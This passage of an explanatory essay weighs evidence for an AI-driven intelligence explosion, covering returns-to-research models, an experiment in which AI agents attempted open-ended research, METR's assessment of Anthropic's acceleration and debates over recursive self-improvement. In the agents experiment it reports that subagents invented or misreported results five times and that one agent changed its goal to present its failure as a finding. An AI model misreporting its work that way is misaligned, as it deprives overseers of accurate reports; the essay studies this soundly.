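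Computing power for experiments is a separate limit. Suppose experiments contribute two-thirds of research input, about the same as computing's share of research spending, and researchers contribute the other third. Doubling the number of AI researchers on the same computers then raises research input by only 26 per cent, which cuts *r* to a third of its value. A central estimate of 1.89 for language models, which Tadepalli cites, would fall to 0.63. Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. According to Tadepalli, Whitfill and Wu found that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computing power if one counts all research computing, but hardly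 at all if one counts only the largest experiments. Small experiments do miss at least some faults, since Marin's 8-billion-parameter model did not show the instability that appeared at 32 billion.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli raises a more basic objection, that models using only *r* treat many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong researcher. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That isn't plausible, and neither is the idea that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

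Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. This distinction formalizes the question about generality, because an AI that is superhuman at half the tasks and useless at the rest has high efficiency but low capability. The number of human researchers and the computing power for running AI researchers both stay fixed.

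The model also depends on how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, nothing can make up for a neglected task. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from a model of AI's effects on the whole economy.

Two limits then apply to research capacity. *L* is the amount of human labour, α is capability, and *X* is the amount of AI labour, measured as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work.

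- Capacity can't exceed *L*/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), even with unlimited AI labour, because people still have to do the remaining tasks.
- Capacity can't exceed *L* + *X*, even if AI can do nearly every task, because there is only so much labour to go round.

How much a missing ability slows research depends greatly on how well a company can work around it. At σ = 0, Amdahl's limit applies, so if AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, research can go at most ten times as fast. With the same share of tasks automated, the limit is about 370 times at σ = 0.61 and more than 700,000 times at σ = 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range.

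With σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's formula gives the following research capacity, as a multiple of what the people could do alone:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in its labour raises capacity from 4.3 to 5.8. When AI labour is only ten times human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent adds almost nothing to capacity, because the same computers have to cover more tasks.

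Tadepalli gives each kind of progress its own version of *r*. The efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles for the same doubling of effort. Growth keeps accelerating, as an explosion requires, only if both are above 1.

Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff puts the efficiency returns at 1.07. Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli gets round this as follows:

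1. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then works out a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. Since 2023 the time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days.
2. About 46 per cent of this growth came from better software, and the rest from more computing power for training. Only the software part counts here.
3. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do.
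4. Together, these figures put the capability returns at 3.45.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from plausible ranges. In 49 per cent of the combinations, both returns were above 1. Only efficiency fell short in 37 per cent, only capability in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli stresses that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the combinations.

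This seems to suggest that a lack of general ability is not the main obstacle. But that conclusion depends on using task length as a measure of difficulty. Tadepalli assumes that an AI with a ten-hour time horizon can do every research task that takes less than ten hours and none that take longer. METR's tasks are scored automatically and have a clear scope, unlike most real research. Ord points out that a model's time horizon could become infinite while the model still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. Finding the hidden clerks in *ULTRADISCOVERY* might take a good scientist an afternoon, yet an AI that can write software for weeks without help might still fail to do it.

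If such tasks make up 5 per cent of AI research and AI never learns to do them, the capability returns would eventually fall to zero, and an explosion would be impossible in Tadepalli's model. Before progress slowed, though, research could become up to 20 times as fast at σ = 0, or about 2,200 times as fast at σ = 0.61. So general adaptive reasoning could be necessary for progress to keep accelerating but not for a large speed-up.

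The estimate of 3.45 for capability returns is also based on little data. Only 15 of METR's tasks with measured times took people longer than four hours, and the estimate uses these to calculate how much work each doubling of the time horizon automates. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the returns to about 1.4, and also setting σ to 0 lowers them to 0.54.

### Research judgement

In Tadepalli's model, an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by *research judgement* (often called research taste), which is skill at choosing questions, designing informative experiments and deciding when to abandon a direction.

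Suppose a company has enough computing power to run 1,000 experiments a month, and one in 50 leads to an improvement, so it makes 20 improvements a month. If better judgement raises the success rate to one in 25, it makes 40 with the same computers. Better judgement can therefore make up for a shortage of computing power, whereas more copies of the same researcher would have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

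Some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, think AI's judgement could become far better than any person's. The argument for a runaway improvement goes roughly like this:

1. The best researchers learn much more from each experiment than other very good researchers do, perhaps ten times as much.
2. Their brains and their training are nearly the same as those of their colleagues, so small differences in a mind can make a large difference to its judgement.
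3. Human judgement shows no sign of being close to a limit, and AI designs can vary far more than human brains do.
4. AI could therefore develop much better judgement than the best researchers have.
5. Better judgement speeds up the research that improves judgement. If each doubling comes sooner than the last, judgement runs away.

The tenfold difference is a guess, and luck may explain some of it. If 1,000 researchers each made five even bets on research directions, about 31 would be right every time by chance, and would probably become known for their taste. The best-known researchers also tend to get the most computing power. Still, it would be surprising if luck explained everything, and people are unlikely to have the best judgement possible.

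The last step is the weakest. It requires something like an *r* above 1 for judgement, which nobody has measured. Choosing better experiments also has a limited benefit, because a success rate of one in fifty can rise at most fiftyfold. After that, AI has to find bigger improvements rather than more of them.

Judgement might be fairly easy to train where experiments are small. An AI could predict the results of tens of thousands of them and learn from its mistakes, which is far more practice than any person gets. Full-size training runs offer much less practice, because a company that runs four at a time, each lasting three months, gets only 16 results a year.

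If AI's judgement matched that of the best researchers but could not exceed it, a company could still run thousands of copies, and human working time would no longer limit research. But the AI would learn no more from each experiment than those researchers do, so progress would depend on how many experiments the company could run.

If AI's judgement stayed well below people's, people could keep choosing the research directions, and Amdahl's law would apply. Or the company could let AI choose and accept more failed experiments. An AI that succeeds once in 500 experiments needs ten times as much computing power as people who succeed once in 50, which is expensive but possible. But if the AI would never try the right idea, its success rate is zero and no amount of computing power helps. In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, giving GPT-5.6 Sol ten times as many actions didn't help it find the missing theory.

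### Is the loop strong enough?

Naam doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would lead to runaway progress. In a September 2026 essay for Noahpinion, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He bases his estimate of the loop's strength on current data, and he expects diminishing returns to continue unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough. He says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

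Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he argues that autonomy doesn't make improvements any easier to find. Even if an AI were an excellent scientist, *r* could still be below 1.

General adaptive reasoning still matters if the loop needs a new concept to sustain itself. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel lets them solve more problems in a given time but does much less to help them solve harder ones. If no single agent can think of the concept the loop needs, a million copies may not help much.

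Naam cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks as evidence that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. If a project required ten such tasks, and failures were independent, AI would complete it alone only about 22 per cent of the time. The models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that took people up to about 15 minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on METR's tasks that took people up to three hours.

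Naam acknowledges that these are different kinds of task. Also, a researcher who steps in may only be saving time, so the records don't prove that the AI would have failed. The records are good evidence that OpenAI's models still needed people in 2026, but weak evidence about how strong the loop would be without human help.

Tadepalli's central estimates are far more favourable to an explosion than Naam's. In the middle of Tadepalli's range, the weaker of the two returns is 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold. The two calculations may not measure the same thing, but even if they do, a gap this large isn't surprising, because estimates of efficiency growth alone differ by more than a factor of ten.

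### How long each generation takes

At *r* = 1.2, the formula implies that each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, infinitely many doublings fit into about nine months. Nobody expects this to happen, and Ord explains one thing that would probably prevent it.

Ord's explanation centres on the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, such as the time from one model starting work on its successor to the successor starting work on the next. If a generation always takes at least a week, there can be at most 52 in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so growth can't become infinite within the year, however large the improvements are, though it can still be faster than exponential.

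Generation times can fall. In Forethought's example, a two-month training run becomes 30 times as efficient, so developers could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. But Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, while developing a new way to print computer chips takes decades. Quick changes like rewriting software would probably stop yielding improvements if everything else stayed the same.

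Ord therefore considers it plausible that progress would go through several phases. It would begin at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI took over, generations would get shorter and the growth rate would rise. Once generations couldn't get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as the technology approached a limit. Only the phase when the growth rate is rising counts as an intelligence explosion, but it could still cover an enormous range of ability.

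It would be hard to predict how far such a process would go. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Growth is accelerating, but the measure never becomes infinite if this pattern continues. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Tadepalli's efficiency estimate of 1.07 is also close to the threshold, where small errors matter a great deal.

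Ord also warns that progress could be dangerously fast without an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there, a decade of progress would take a year. By Amdahl's law, an AI that works 100 times as fast as people could achieve that tenfold speedup while people still did about 9 per cent of the original work.

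## What research done by AI systems shows so far

If people still do 9 per cent of the research, it matters a lot which 9 per cent. In Anthropic's training-code task and in Chen and colleagues' experiments, people had already chosen the goals and the measures of success. Such experiments are good tests of the middle of a research project, but much weaker tests of the start, when somebody has to decide what would count as an answer, and of the point when somebody has to decide whether to give up an approach that isn't working.

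Some developers have had AI systems write whole papers and sent the papers to conferences for blind review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two successes from 2025. The company Sakana submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. A system called Zochi had a paper accepted at a major conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

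But acceptance is weak evidence of good research. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of being accepted, a developer who submits twenty such papers has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

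### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the main question from a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

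- *Personas* asks whether one can measure a language model's personality traits separately, and control them, by changing the model's parameters.
- *TabPFN* concerns a type of neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. Its predictions can get worse without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when this happens but ignores harmless changes. The alarm also had to exploit something special about this type of network.

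The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model usage, further credit for graphics processors, its own computer and access to the open web. Each could also delegate work to other agents. For criticism, it could use three outside AI reviewing tools and an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper.

People set the question and the budget, and they gave the final verdict. They also intervened three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite. The agents did everything else, from choosing hypotheses to writing up the results.

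The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent worked out that a system directory was missing and fixed the problem. Of eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The research went badly. The original authors gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents had chosen their data and experiments poorly, and they found the writing very hard to follow. But they found a few minor results interesting. For example, training a model on harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the Personas agent found that training it only on the *style* of such answers didn't.

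### How the agents handled failed ideas

These runs are direct evidence about theory revision because the logs record what each agent did after it encountered evidence against its initial theory. Each agent still had plenty of time and money to find a better theory.

Both agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original researchers' early ideas. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within about ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. The Personas agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods, but it settled on the first method after five hours and ignored the other two.

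The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then changed the goal and spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could work, on the grounds that its own attempts had failed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

Small experiments can easily mislead. Suppose an alarm is right 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. With only 20 test cases, a standard statistical test would miss the difference about 87 per cent of the time. Six alarms this accurate would have a 45 per cent chance of all failing the test. With 500 cases, the test would almost always detect the difference.

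Marin's team changed the network when replacing the optimiser and capping the updates did not stabilise training. It could instead have made the same mistake and concluded that nobody can train a model of that size stably.

So the agents gave up their first theories too easily, if anything, but they refused to give up the conclusion that nothing better was possible. Revising a theory well requires judging how strong the evidence is, and the agents treated a small failed experiment as conclusive.

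The two agents were better at smaller revisions. The Personas agent compared its method with a rival under the same training budget, and the result overturned its paper's main claim. When a new experiment seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make its paper look stronger. Agents working under them invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught it each time.

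AI reviewers gave the agents plenty of warning that their papers were poor. The TabPFN agent's paper got a "weak reject" in each of ten rounds of review. The reviewers also spotted many of the flaws that the human graders later objected to, such as the Personas agent's hand-picked traits. But they listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

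If the AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could train better research judgement by rewarding a model whenever its work passes review. Kirgis and colleagues think this is possible, but note that both papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The researchers also tried to have AI improve the agents. After some pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to change the agents' software and instructions to prevent the same failures. Fable showed much the same weakness as the agents. It made broad changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to solve the main problems.

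### How much two papers can prove

Two failures are very weak evidence of how often such agents fail. If the agents could answer half of all questions like these, they would still fail on both questions a quarter of the time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78 per cent.

The logs are better evidence than the grades, because the same weaknesses appeared in all five runs. Two of these were pilot runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning. Another repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool, to check whether the original software had caused the weaknesses. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out different hypotheses, which left little for developing the one it chose. It did find a real dataset to work with, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data. All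 five runs covered the same two questions, though, and the agents might do better on others.

There was also no comparison with doctoral students given the same question and six days, and many of them would probably have failed too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the graders objected to the choice of experiments, not to how few there were, and that the agents didn't use the time and money they had. These are fair points, but they don't show how well a person would have done.

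The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Some of the main researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. Each agent had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to present its failure as a finding. The co-authors disagree on what went wrong, with some blaming a lack of creativity and others blaming poor reasoning or a tendency to stick to an early belief. Knowing the cause would be useful because an agent that has run out of ideas needs a different remedy from one that has ideas but never returns to them.

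The biggest uncertainty is whether an intelligence explosion requires research on open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on such questions and how much consists of improving a known score. Patel and Clark would expect it to be mostly the latter.

The same agents might have been very useful to a researcher directing them. A researcher who read the Personas agent's first bad review could have told it to go back to the two methods it had ignored. That would have taken a few minutes, and the agent could have done the days of engineering that followed. Kirgis and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with AI greatly speeding up research at a company where people still choose the direction.

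### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It draws on benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

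METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 this number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

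Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the result depends a good deal on how researchers analyse the benchmarks. It also depends on which models they include. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that an earlier figure, from the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was lower because it left out newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

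| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's index, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's index, without them | 1.7 |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 |
| Lowest and highest across methods of analysis | 1.1 and 2.9 |

All of these estimates are above 1, so progress on the benchmarks probably sped up, but the size of the speed-up is much less certain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return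 to normal.

Most tasks in the index have answers that are easy to check. METR is less sure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at broader and vaguer tasks. A model could keep scoring higher on the index without getting better at noticing that an approach it has spent four days on is hopeless.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute had been growing steadily all along, which wouldn't explain why the pace of progress suddenly doubled.

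METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributed mostly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous work, though METR saw some signs that this would soon change. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

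The staff's own estimates of their productivity are much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster.

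Still, a twelvefold gain for researchers might be consistent with a doubling for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her argument runs:

1. AI progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If the overall pace doubles while compute grows as before, software has to improve more than twice as fast. If each used to contribute half of the progress, for example, software has to improve three times as fast. Allowing for other causes, she uses a range of two to three.
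2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If both are equally important, and only the researchers speed up, their work has to speed up by the *square* of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need to be faster still to keep up the pace. She guesses that they now have to be about 10 times as fast.

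Cotra stresses that this is very uncertain. The second step is especially sensitive to the assumed contributions of researchers and experiments. If experiments contribute two-thirds of research input and researchers only one-third, the figure has to be cubed, which gives 8 to 27 times. The match between her guess and the Slack polls is weak evidence because both numbers are so rough.

If she is right, then by Amdahl's law the work left to people used to take at most a tenth of their time. That tenth could still include most of the research judgement.

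### The redactions and Anthropic's risk reports

Most of the evidence behind these conclusions is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra, the removed evidence includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration. Anthropic says publishing the material could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

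METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Its staff disagreed about parts of the evidence, much of which had more than one plausible interpretation. For instance, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

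METR had also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In that report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less sure than before because its best tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

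METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it judged that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the size and wording of a staff survey, and said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration well before AI fully automated research.

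Anthropic has since come closer to that view. In a filing before its planned sale of shares, it said that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who thinks the company already meets it, says the definition requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI to be a plausible cause. A company could meet both conditions while its employees made every important decision, so meeting them would show that AI had started the feedback loop but not that AI could sustain it.

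When METR's assessment came out, McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including how that pace compared with this definition.

### What the companies measure themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish figures on how much research their models do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

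Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people intervened in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The agents therefore completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone, compared with 86 per cent of the tasks under 15 minutes in the records that Naam cites. Some of the interventions may only have saved time. But if longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, the lower rate on longer tasks is roughly what we would expect from Kirgis and colleagues' logs.

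According to Anthropic's index, Claude "led" an estimated 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. An AI system can also lead a project without having chosen its goal, as the TabPFN agent did for six days.

Nobody has independently checked these figures, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It isn't obvious which way the companies would be tempted to skew the figures, since a company about to sell shares might want its progress to look fast, while one that expects regulation might prefer it to look slow. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is so large that some real change seems likely, though the models could be using a very different standard for "leading" than a researcher would.

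### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks people have read too much into METR's results. He works at OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, but says that his views are his own. He distinguishes two things:

- *Weak recursion* means that a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways.
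- *Strong recursion* means that a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened.

Ball considers METR's assessment good evidence of weak recursion, but he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion in either the assessment or the companies' own figures. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball asks "who, exactly, is doing the specifying". He suspects that researchers do most of it, working towards goals that managers and executives have set.

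Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents questions that left a lot unspecified, and the agents had trouble with the unspecified parts. This matters for an intelligence explosion because AI that depends on people for its specifications can't sustain the loop of AI improving AI without them.

But people and AI can share the work of specifying tasks. A manager might tell an AI to make the next model better at mathematics, and the AI might turn this into fifty precise tasks for other agents. Kirgis and colleagues' agents already divided up their work this way. If people at a company once wrote fifty specifications a week and now write one, AI has taken over most of the specifying, but the company still counts as an example of weak recursion by Ball's definition.

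Ball also argues that METR ruled out only one kind of computing power as the cause. Training compute may not have grown faster than before, but AI companies now use vastly more computing power to *run* their models, which write code, design experiments and generate training data. So the speed-up may depend on how much money Anthropic can spend. This doesn't contradict METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration, since running more copies of a model is one way to use AI. But it means we can't tell from METR's figures whether *r* is above 1, because *r* describes what would happen if computing power stayed fixed.

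Ball thinks weak recursion could be harmful, and he expects that it could make AI progress faster over the next year than it has ever been. He supports putting outside evaluators inside AI companies but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same assessment. He thinks it shows that full recursive self-improvement may be close, because research is already going about twice as fast and METR found no clear bottleneck. He also suspects the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. He may be right, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative, but METR also said much of it was open to several interpretations. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

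He and Ball could agree on almost everything METR measured. They disagree about whether an AI that assists researchers today will soon be able to replace them. If the next models overcome the agents' inability to start again after a failed approach, weak recursion could become strong recursion quite quickly. If they don't, AI could go on speeding up research for years while people remained indispensable. Kirgis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the fastest progress in METR's data came from newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Kirgis's team plans to repeat its experiment with more papers and stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

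## Whether skill at AI research spreads to other fields

Suppose later models overcome the weaknesses of Kirgis and colleagues' agents, and AI systems take over AI research completely, choosing the questions, running the experiments and training their own successors. It still isn't obvious that they could develop a drug, design a bridge or win an election.

### Ways to get from AI research to everything else

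Skill at AI research might transfer directly to other fields. An AI that can work out why a training run has become unstable knows how to compare explanations, design a test to distinguish them, and notice when leaked data have made the results unreliable. Someone investigating why a drug helps only some patients needs the same skills, but must also know a lot of pharmacology. Chalmers's argument depends on such a link, since it assumes that as the ability that amplifies itself grows, other abilities grow with it.

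AI researchers might also invent a better way of learning. It could let a model learn much more from the same amount of data or experience (higher *sample efficiency*) and keep improving while in use (*continual learning*). Such an AI could study medicine much as a student does and then get better on the job.

Alternatively, the automated researchers could keep today's methods and mass-produce training environments, such as simulated patients, factories and parliaments, for the next model to practise on. Skills would not have to transfer between fields, because the model would practise each field separately.

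AI 2027 is a detailed scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expect that once an AI is extremely good at AI research, "lots of these skills will transfer to other domains". They think this is especially likely if the AI also trains in environments that teach general skills.

They estimate that broadening an AI from AI research to all cognitive work takes about as much progress as separates the median researcher at a leading AI company from the best researcher there. That seems small, because those two people have read the same papers and work on the same problems, whereas an AI researcher who wanted to become a trial lawyer would have to learn a new profession.

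Critics have complained that the claim that skill at AI research spreads to other fields is too important to rest on so little argument. One of AI 2027's authors has agreed that the team didn't justify it thoroughly, but gave two reasons for believing it. An AI that is superhuman at long projects in many different situations probably has planning skills that are useful anywhere. And an AI with superhuman sample efficiency could learn what it needs for a new field very quickly.

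The argument from planning skills is stronger if AI research is varied, and Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that it requires a broad set of abilities. They also suggest that a great engineer and a great scientist may differ mainly in what they know, rather than in general habits such as making plans and noticing when they are stuck. But an AI could have excellent general habits and still be bad at something it had never practised.

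### Reed's argument that ability needs practice

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks an AI company cut off from the rest of the economy could keep raising its models' scores on its own tests and end up with models that only appear to be approaching superintelligence.

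Reed argues that AI, like people, can't get good at most things without practice. If models had a single underlying intelligence that rose with each generation, we would expect their abilities to rise together. Instead, models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while losing at noughts and crosses. Reed also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. Mechanize says each environment takes one engineer about a week and fixes a single failure noticed in a leading model. To Reed, this looks like building superintelligence one patch at a time. Mechanize's work is fairly weak evidence for his view, though, because companies would pay for separate environments even if skills transferred quite well, as long as practising a skill directly was quicker.

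Reed next claims that most fields leave almost no record of people doing the work. The internet contains plenty of writing *about* running a company or winning an election, but very little that records someone doing it step by step. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours making up for the missing data to make AI good at programming. He thinks most fields lack data in the same way now.

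Reed doubts that AI companies could simulate the missing practice, for two reasons. The first is that an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a skill without trying it in the real world. Even in programming, he says, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the submissions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a popular test. The second reason is more speculative and comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers and rivals reveal what they want through their choices. Until someone makes them an offer, that information may not exist, so even a brilliant designer of simulations would have to invent it.

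He concludes that AI will have to acquire most abilities through use in the real economy, which is slow and expensive. An AI company could instead recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and recording the people who work in them, but that would also be slow and expensive.

### Coding and negotiating

To see how much the missing record matters, compare fixing a bug with negotiating the price of a machine part.

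A public code repository often contains a bug report, the code before and after the fix, and tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. A developer can remove the fix, have a model try to fix the bug, and run the tests. If each attempt takes five minutes, a thousand copies of the model working at once make 288,000 attempts a day.

Negotiation leaves a much less complete written record. Books offer advice, such as letting the other side name a price first, and a company's files contain the signed contract. But neither includes the lowest price the seller would have accepted, because the seller kept it secret. Without that price, nobody can tell from the contract whether the buyer did well.

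Now suppose the developer has one copy of the model play the buyer and another play the seller. The simulated sellers accept any offer of at least $90, but real sellers' costs have gone up and they refuse anything below $97. The model learns to offer exactly $90, which is the best possible price in the simulation but is refused by every real seller. More simulated deals wouldn't help, because the simulated sellers would still accept $90.

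A better simulation would include many kinds of seller, some who accept $85 and others who hold out for $110. The model would then learn to find out what kind of seller it was facing before settling on an offer. This weakens Reed's argument, because the simulation no longer has to get the sellers exactly right. But it still has to include whatever sellers care about. If many of them would take a lower price from a customer who always pays on time, and the designer never thought of that, the model won't learn to offer prompt payment.

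Reed has had a similar experience with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He enjoys planning for weeks beforehand, and says the game stops resembling his plans after about five minutes.

### The reply from efficient learning

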